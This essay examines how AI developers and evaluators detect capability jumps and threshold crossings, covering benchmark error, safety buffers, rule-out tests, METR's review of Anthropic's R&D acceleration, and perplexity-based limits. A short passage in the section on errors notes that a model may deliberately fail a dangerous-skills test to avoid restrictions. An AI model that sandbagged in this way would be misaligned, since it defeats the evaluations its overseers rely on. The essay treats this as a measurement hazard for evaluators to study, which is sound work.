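A tester also can't always create an intermediate task. They can easily halve the difference in sugar between two cups, but there may be no task halfway between finding a flaw in a program and writing code that exploits it. The belief that one small step can't make a large difference therefore has much better support for sweetness than for task difficulty.

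Models that are close in training may not be close in ability either. Baherwani and colleagues found that the ability to continue a repeated list could appear between two neighbouring checkpoints, which differ only by a short stretch of training. Someone who knows how little sugar was added in Luce's series can be fairly sure that the taste has hardly changed, but knowing that a model was trained only a little longer doesn't justify the same confidence about its abilities.

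### Errors that more testing does not remove

Dzhafarov and Perry imagine a robot that responds to any line by drawing one 10% longer. If an experimenter calls each new line a "match" and asks the robot to match it, the line more than doubles in length after eight steps. Repeating each step and averaging the results wouldn't remove the error, because the robot makes the same one every time.

If testers give each new AI model slightly better tools than the last, enough to raise its score by 2 points, then after ten such improvements the score will have risen by 20 points even if the models themselves are no better. To separate the effect of the tools from any improvement in the models, the testers would have to run an old model with the new tools.

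Random and systematic errors combine like this:

typical error = √(random error² + systematic error²)

When test items have leaked, a larger test can make a tester more confident in a wrong estimate, because adding items narrows the interval around the score without removing the bias. Suppose a model's true success rate is 50%, but a tenth of the items appeared in its training data and it gets all of those right. Its expected score is 55%. With 200 items, the 95% interval around that score runs from about 48 to 62%, which includes the true rate. With 20,000 items, it runs from about 54.3 to 55.7%, which excludes it.

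Some systematic errors cancel in comparisons. If a faulty grader takes 3 points off every model's score, the differences between models don't change. Errors from leaked test items often don't cancel, because a newer model may have trained on items published after its predecessor was finished. The score can then jump between releases without any change in ability. Testing on new, unpublished items would reveal this, but rerunning the old ones would not.

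Weak prompts and missing tools usually make a model score below its ability. If a model could solve 60% of a set of tasks but its tools crash on a quarter of the ones it could solve, it scores 45%. In a test of dangerous skills, a score that is too low is more worrying than one that is too high, because an attacker may have better tools than the tester. A model may also fail on purpose, for instance to avoid restrictions that a high score would trigger, and it may fail again if the test is repeated.

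### The missing unit of ability

Nineteenth-century psychologists used just noticeable differences as units of sensation. Testers can't use a benchmark score's margin of error the same way, because it shrinks whenever they add items. Scores can be measured in percentage points, but a gain of one point may not reflect the same gain in ability everywhere on the scale.

*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, a blog post by Lizka Vaintrob (2026), argues that most graphs of benchmark scores over time are misleading. The typical benchmark is a "grab-bag" of tasks. By choosing the tasks and their weights, its designers stretch some parts of the scale and compress others. When FrontierMath had 300 problems, a rise of 20 percentage points meant 60 more correct answers. The model might have become much better at mathematics, or it might have learned one skill that those 60 problems had in common.

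On this view, scores can roughly rank models and show when they reach a milestone, but they can't show that progress is slowing or that models are halfway to some goal. Vaintrob doubts that combining benchmarks solves the problem, because they tend to share the same distortions. Twenty benchmarks with the same trend might provide only about as much evidence as three independent ones.

*General capability* (Lewis, 2026), a longer forum post, extends the criticism to measures designed to avoid these problems. One is Epoch AI's capabilities index, which takes the same approach as Ho and colleagues' combined scale and uses the logistic curve to convert scores into ability. With a slope of 1, a rise from 27 to 50% counts as one unit and a rise from 50 to 88% counts as two. Those sizes come from the curve, and other curves could fit the data as well. If each benchmark could have its own rising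 curve of any shape, the scores would establish only the order of the models.

Lewis doesn't think the choice of curve matters much in practice, since the index correlates at about 0.97 with a simple ranking of the models. A more serious problem is that people design benchmarks to separate the models available at the time. The index shows progress speeding up in 2024, when many new benchmarks focused on reasoning just as developers began releasing models trained to reason. The newer benchmarks also separate models of similar ability about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones. The apparent acceleration could therefore come partly from the tests, although Lewis describes the evidence as far from conclusive.

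An obvious reply is to use a quantity that already has a unit. Vaintrob makes an exception for such measures, including METR's time horizons, the time people save by using AI, and the profits AI agents earn. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* describes METR's apparent hope that human working time could be a common unit for almost any model and task.

Lewis objects that hours give a very different picture from scores. On METR's suite, the time horizon doubles with roughly every 6 points of score. Five imaginary models that improve at that rate would look like this:

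| Model | Tasks passed | Time horizon | Gain in score | Gain in horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 1 hour | – | – |
| 2 | 46% | 2 hours | 6 points | 1 hour |
| 3 | 52% | 4 hours | 6 points | 2 hours |
| 4 | 58% | 8 hours | 6 points | 4 hours |
| 5 | 64% | 16 hours | 6 points | 8 hours |

Every step is the same size in points, but in hours the last step is as large as all the progress from zero to model 4. Lewis finds a real case even harder to believe. METR's time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was more than double its estimate for Opus 4.5, so if ability were proportional to time horizon, that update would have been a larger advance than all previous progress in AI.

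Lewis suspects the explanation is that the time a person needs may grow exponentially with a task's difficulty. The length of a "two-hour task" also depends on who attempts it. On tasks taken from METR's software, METR's own staff were about ten times as fast as its hired testers.

Win rates are a better measure in games. A standard statistical model gives each player a strength, and doubling it doubles the player's odds of winning against any opponent. This unit suits chess ability because being good at chess largely consists of winning at chess. It is less suitable elsewhere, since an AI model that beats another in programming contests at odds of 1,000 to 1 is not necessarily a thousand times better at programming.

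Lewis considers money the least bad option, because people care about it directly. What customers will pay for a better model shows how much they value the improvement, but not how much more capable the model is. Economic effects also depend on how people use the technology. While time horizons rose from about one hour to five, METR's studies first found that AI slowed software developers by about 20%, then found, with many caveats, that it sped them up by about 20%.

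The reply therefore works for claims about the natural quantity itself. A tester can say that a model completes tasks twice as long as its predecessor could, or does a job at half the price, but it doesn't follow that the model has twice the ability. Similarly, a tester can measure a jump in true success rate without a unit of ability. A rise from 10 to 70% on a stated task means 60 more successes per hundred attempts, however intelligence is scaled.

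### Cut-offs still need a buffer

Even with a clear unit and a very large test, some models will be too close to a cut-off for a tester to classify. This part of the perceptual models also applies to scores, as does the practical lesson of Williamson's margins, which is to leave a buffer. With scores, the tester can calculate how wide the buffer should be.

Suppose a developer wants to add safeguards to any model whose true success rate on a dangerous task is 50% or more. Suppose too that weak prompting could be hiding up to b points of that rate. To catch at least 95% of models at the cut-off, the developer should act whenever:

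score ≥ 50 − b − 1.64 × standard error

If b is 5 points and the test has 400 independent items, the standard error is about 2.5 points and the developer should act at a score of about 41%. With 10,000 items, that score rises to about 44%. Adding more items can't raise it above 45%, because a larger test doesn't improve the prompting. The developer might reduce b by trying better prompts and tools, but someone could still find a better method later.

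The buffer causes false alarms. Some models that score 42% have a true success rate of 42%, and the developer would add safeguards that these models don't need. A larger test reduces the number of such cases, and better prompting reduces it further.

This buffer covers errors in measuring the current model. It gives advance warning about later models only if success rises in small steps. An experimenter adding sugar can make each step as small as they like, so the series can't skip the region just below the cut-off. But if a model's true success rate on the dangerous task jumps from 20 to 80% between releases, no score will fall within the buffer.

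## How jumps and threshold crossings are detected in practice

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a policy or law requires further action. Because a model can jump over a buffer, developers use other methods to decide whether it has crossed a threshold. They test whether the model lacks the ability, compare it with models they have already assessed, and look for breaks in the trend from one release to the next.

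### Ruling an ability out

A rule-out test consists of tasks that any model with the dangerous ability should be able to do. If a model fails all of 20 independent attempts, the tester can be 95% confident that its true success rate on these tasks is below 14%, and can argue that it lacks the ability. Passing is much weaker evidence that a model has the ability, because the tasks are usually easier than actually causing the harm. A model that passes all 20 may be far more capable than the threshold requires or still fall short of it.

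A rule-out test can reveal a jump only when a model goes from failing to passing. Changes in capability before or after that point may not affect the score at all.

Some tests measure how much a model helps people. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes simulations in which novices attempt a sequence of steps from a biological weapons attack, some with access to a model and some without. If 20% of novices would succeed alone and 50% with the model, a trial would need about 39 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A smaller trial could easily find no statistically significant benefit even though the model more than doubles the success rate, so testers should check how large a benefit is still consistent with the results.

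In 2025 several developers added safeguards because they could not rule out a dangerous ability, though they had not shown that it was present. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* cites Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think as examples. This approach is cautious, and the developer does not have to measure exactly how dangerous the model is. But the developer then learns nothing more from the test about later models.

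In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had passed nearly all of the tests meant to rule out an ability to automate AI research. The model's *System Card* (2026), which sets out its test results, treats these tests as no longer informative. They could not distinguish a model that had just exceeded the level they measure from one that could replace a research team.

Developers can survey their own staff instead, but surveys also have problems. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. The staff survey had a small sample and coarse answer options, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research considerably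 before it could automate all of it. METR based its agreement on other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field.

### When to test again

Early safety policies tied the timing of tests to increases in computing power. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for new tests after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which counts better training methods as if they were extra computing power, and at least every three months. OpenAI's draft policy of the same year set the interval at a twofold increase, and Google DeepMind's 2024 policy aimed for a sixfold one. These rules limited the amount of training between tests, but a particular skill might still improve a great deal between two neighbouring checkpoints.

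Raw operation counts, unadjusted for better methods, are an even weaker guide. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed in December 2026 that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, including models that advanced the state of the art. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, covers the disclosure. A rule that applied only to single training runs above 10²⁶ operations would have missed those models.

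The third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force when Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview, relies on comparing new models with earlier ones. The company must regularly publish Risk Reports on the safety of its models, and it did so in February and August 2026. If it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those in the last report, it must also publish a discussion of how the new model changes the analysis. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview met this condition.

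Comparing against the last report protects against some drift, but each new report moves the reference point. The policy also sets no numerical threshold for a significant improvement, so two careful people could disagree about whether a modest one qualifies. A developer could reduce such disagreement by choosing a capability index in advance and specifying the rise that would trigger a new assessment.

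### The bend in Anthropic's index

Anthropic has such an index, the AECI, which is its version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, though it uses it to study trends. The online explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* points out that the method can estimate a model's position from any subset of the benchmarks, so developers don't have to run every test on every model. Anyone with the underlying scores can therefore also drop one benchmark at a time and see whether an apparent jump remains.

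Mythos Preview scored well above the earlier trend on the index. To measure the acceleration, Anthropic calculated a slope ratio, which is the recent rate of improvement divided by the earlier rate. The ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on the breakpoint, the date at which the calculation switches from the old trend to the new one.

Simple arithmetic explains the wide range. Let b be the earlier rate in points per year, t the number of years since the breakpoint, and d the new model's distance above the old trend. If the model at the breakpoint was exactly on the trend, then:

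slope ratio = (b × t + d) / (b × t) = 1 + d / (b × t)

With an earlier rate of 13.6 points a year and a model 5.8 points above trend, the results are:

| Breakpoint before the new model | Expected gain (points) | Actual gain (points) | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 1.7 | 7.5 | 4.4 |
| 2 months | 2.3 | 8.1 | 3.6 |
| 3 months | 3.4 | 9.2 | 2.7 |
| 6 months | 6.8 | 12.6 | 1.85 |
| 12 months | 13.6 | 19.4 | 1.4 |

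The surplus is 5.8 points in every row. A recent breakpoint makes progress look very fast because the surplus is spread over a short time, while an early one spreads it over a longer time and makes progress look slower.

Errors also change the ratio more when the breakpoint is recent. If the model at a two-month breakpoint was really 1 point below the trend, the ratio rises from 3.6 to 4.0, and if it was 1 point above, the ratio falls to 3.1. With a six-month breakpoint, the same errors move the ratio only between 1.7 and 2.0.

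Anthropic's threshold for automated research is the compression of two years of progress into one, a ratio of 2. On these figures, progress exceeds that rate only if the breakpoint is less than about five months before Mythos Preview. Data from a single new model can't determine which breakpoint is right.

### A step or a steeper slope

The slope ratio also assumes that progress sped up and stayed faster. Mythos Preview could instead have been a one-off step, after which progress continued at the old rate. Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the model was a single data point and may have reflected a one-off increase in training compute.

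A one-off step and a steeper slope fit Mythos Preview equally well, but they imply different results for later models. After a one-off step, a model six months later would still be 5.8 points above the old trend. If the slope had risen 1.85-fold, the model would be 11.6 points above it, and if the slope had risen 3.6-fold, about 23 points.

Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released shortly after announcing Mythos Preview, was only about 1 point above the old trend. That is less than a month of progress at the earlier rate, whereas Mythos Preview was about five months ahead. This suggests that the improvement had not reached every new Claude model, which fits a jump in one model somewhat better than a general acceleration. But Opus 4.7 came too soon after Mythos Preview to show which explanation is right.

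The size of the jump also depended on the test. *How good is Mythos?* estimated that Mythos Preview was less than a month ahead of trend, while Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity ability put it about seven months ahead.

A better way to find a break is to fit several trends to part of the data and compare how well they predict the rest. Epoch AI did this with historical data, using curves that included a straight line and one that keeps getting steeper. Three of the four measures it studied showed strong evidence of acceleration, apparently driven by models trained to reason. The fourth was unlikely to reveal a break even if there was one.

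Epoch AI dates the break in its capabilities index to April 2024, after which the best score rose about 90% faster. METR's time horizons show a smaller acceleration of 40%, starting in October 2024. The date and size of a sudden change in pace can therefore depend on the measure, even for the same models. Lewis's objection also applies here, because the benchmarks in the index changed around the same time as the models.

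### Was AI speeding up the research?

Anthropic's threshold applies only to progress that AI itself has accelerated, so a bend in the index alone would not cross it. The company concluded that the gains in Mythos Preview came from other factors. It said it was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model, and that it would keep monitoring how much the model contributed to its research.

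The evidence included staff's experience of using the model. Anthropic's card describes an internal survey and gives three excerpts showing how the model fell short of the company's research scientists and engineers. Staff estimated their productivity gain at about fourfold, but Anthropic judged the effect on the overall pace of progress to be well below twofold.

Those two figures can both be right, because research needs computing power as well as labour. Suppose, for illustration, that the pace of progress rises with the square root of effective labour. Making every researcher four times as productive would then double the pace, which is exactly the threshold. If labour mattered a little less, the pace would not quite double. So if the fourfold figure is accurate, the company's conclusion depends heavily on how labour and computing power combine, which nobody has measured well.

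Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions the fourfold figure. It proposes asking employees who have thought carefully about it and adjusting for low-value work that people do only because AI makes it easy. For example, an engineer who writes four times as much code is less than four times as productive if much of the extra code hardly matters.

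Finding the cause of faster progress helps with forecasting. AI-driven progress may compound, because each better model speeds up work on the next, whereas a lucky discovery by a human team may not happen again. But the cause doesn't affect how dangerous the current model is or how quickly a buffer runs out. If a threshold counts only AI-driven acceleration, capabilities can advance rapidly for other reasons without crossing it.

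### METR's assessment of Anthropic

By autumn 2026, there were more models to fit a trend line to. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal data that outsiders rarely see. Over eleven weeks, a team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed results for released and unreleased models.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) sets out the main figures:

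| | Recent rate divided by earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from the AECI | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Estimate with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The earlier period runs from March 2024 to October 2025. The confidence interval accounts for chance scatter around the trends. The range across methods reflects how much the result depends on the analyst's decisions, and it extends lower than the interval. At the lower end of that range, Anthropic's progress had barely sped up.

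METR offers two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's older models may have been better than their scores suggested, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The earlier period also begins almost exactly when Epoch AI's index shows the whole industry speeding up. If Anthropic sped up later than the rest, some of its 1.9-fold acceleration could be catching up. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR named slow earlier growth and overfitting to benchmarks as reasons the estimate might be too high.

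The extra models helped show whether Mythos Preview was a single step or part of a wider change of pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could support a single step at Mythos with no other change of pace. The internal models don't fit that account because they continue to pull away from the old trend. Including them also raised the estimated slope ratio to about 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier system card for one of Anthropic's small Haiku models. The late-September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had given a speed-up of 1.5 or more.

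A jump and a steeper slope can also occur together. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one matched the data quite well. This is an informal fit on a web forum, with only a handful of points. Still, it shows that adding a jump to the model lowers the estimated acceleration, because the jump accounts for some of the gains that would otherwise be attributed to the slope.

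METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It thought other factors had probably contributed to the faster progress of late 2025, which is in line with what Anthropic said about Mythos Preview. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take METR's figures to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Attributing 80% of the extra 0.9 to AI gives the same number (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7). Even their most aggressive forecast, made less than three months earlier, had given a speed-up that large less than a 4% chance.

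The 80% figure is a judgement, not a measurement. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and some put the speed-up as high as twelvefold in informal polls on the company's messaging system. METR gave those polls little weight because people had answered without much thought.

Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the member's work. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased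 models. The redacted material may well make a stronger case than the index does, but readers have to rely on METR's judgment of it.

### A threshold at exactly two

Anthropic said publicly in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate in a private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

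No available method can distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's later interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is more than forty times as wide as the gap between them. The evidence shows only that the company is near the threshold, but saying that the factor is below 2 suggests that the company has been found to be on the safe side of it.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra went further and wrote that, based on METR's report and Anthropic's policy, the threshold for dramatic acceleration seemed to have been crossed.

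In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows this because the threshold covers acceleration that the company either observes or expects.

Acting on expected progress gives the company time to prepare, and means it doesn't have to prove that a noisy estimate has passed 2. But outsiders can't check an expectation against test results, particularly when the forecasts behind it are confidential. Nearly four months also passed between the July models that METR thinks may have crossed the early warning threshold and Anthropic's statement. At 1.9 times the old rate, that is more than seven months of earlier progress.

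A fixed buffer could have been too small for either kind of change. Suppose a developer leaves room for six months of progress at the old rate of 13.6 points a year, or 6.8 points. If Mythos Preview's predecessor two months earlier was on the trend, the 8.1-point step between them was larger than the buffer. At the recent rate of about 29 points a year, which dprkay reads from METR's graph, a developer would use up the buffer in less than three months even without a jump. A developer who wants to keep six months of warning has to widen the buffer as progress speeds up, or test more often.

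### Perplexity as a yardstick

Indexes depend on benchmarks, which saturate. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argues that developers should track a more basic measure, how well their models predict text, and publishes OpenAI's own record as a first step.

Perplexity is another way of expressing the loss that developers monitor in training:

perplexity = exp(average loss per token)

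A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Lower perplexity is better. Pachocki favours this measure, arguing that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from learning to predict, or equivalently compress, a very large body of text, and that later methods mainly use what the model has already learned.

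Under the proposal, developers would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each would commit not to pass a limit until it had reached a certain milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. But Kaplan finds three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

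The most important for detecting jumps is that pretraining loss ignores reinforcement learning, which comes later. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, gives the figures for several older models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

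GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher on the index, which is more than a year's improvement at Anthropic's earlier rate of progress. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. The mismatch is smaller among Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had index scores of 130, 133 and 140, but a limit on loss alone would not have distinguished them because their losses were nearly equal.

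Kaplan has two other objections to such a limit. Developers could change the loss by adjusting how they train the model or format the test, without changing the model's abilities much. They would also have a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which the limit would not count and which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. More progress might then come from reinforcement learning, where loss can't detect it.

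A common limit would also require a common way to measure loss. Each developer currently calculates loss on its own code. According to oaoage, readers can therefore compare the slopes of two companies' curves but not their levels. For a common measurement, the companies would have to agree on a body of text, keep it out of everyone's training data, and correct for differences in how models divide text into tokens.

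Developers can calculate Pachocki's measure, perplexity, before reinforcement learning begins, when the model has yet to gain many of its practical skills, so they can use it to detect a stronger model earlier than with any benchmark of the finished product. It also reflects improvements in training methods that a count of computing operations would miss. A METR staff member quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) makes this point and considers perplexity a much better measure than computing power, but doubts that it is exactly the right one.

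机器之心 reports that an internal Anthropic model from November 2026 had a much lower loss than its predecessors and scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. A limit on loss might have flagged that model before its later training. But overall loss can change smoothly while a single ability appears suddenly, as the experiments on individual tokens showed, so such a limit gives little warning of any particular dangerous skill.

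Anthropic wants to combine measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is accelerating AI research. Using several measures makes the limits harder to game, since a change that makes one measure look better may not affect the others. It also creates more chances for a false alarm, and the developers would have to decide in advance what to do when the measures disagree.

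### How long detection takes

Suppose a developer's models have been improving by 13.6 index points a year and the rate then doubles. The developer finishes a model every two months, and the scores scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 2 points. For simplicity, assume the developer knows the old trend exactly and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm in each test.

A model then has to score 3.3 points above the old trend to count as a significant departure. The first model after the change scores 2.3 points above the trend on average and has about a 30% chance of reaching that threshold. The second scores 4.5 points above on average and has about a 73% chance. The developer will therefore probably notice the change within four months.

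It takes longer to establish that the change is a steeper slope and not a one-off step. The developer has to fit a separate line to the new models, without assuming where it starts, and show that it is steeper than the old one. This succeeds about half the time with three new models and about 80% of the time with four. The fourth model arrives eight months after the change, by which time capability has risen by 18 points instead of the expected 9. More frequent testing shortens the delay only if the extra scores come from models that really differ, since several checkpoints of one model may share the same chance deviation from the trend.

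Other changes would come to light sooner or not at all, depending on the tool:

| What changes | Best chance of catching it | Likely to miss it |
|---|---|---|
| One dangerous skill jumps | A test of that skill with hard enough tasks, on the first model that has it | Loss, and an index of general ability |
| Pretraining improves sharply | Loss, before reinforcement learning starts | A count of computing operations, if the gain came from better methods |
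| Reinforcement learning makes a model much better | An index, once the developer tests the trained model | Pretraining loss |
| The pace of progress doubles | An index followed over several models, after about eight months | Comparison of each model only with the one before |

These delays apply to someone inside the company. Anthropic let its staff use an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour internal review, and published the system card on 7 April. During those six weeks, outsiders relying on published results would have underestimated the end of the trend by 5.8 points. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to give independent evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. Without such access, the public has to wait for the developer to publish, and by early December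 Anthropic had not released its internal models from August, September and November.
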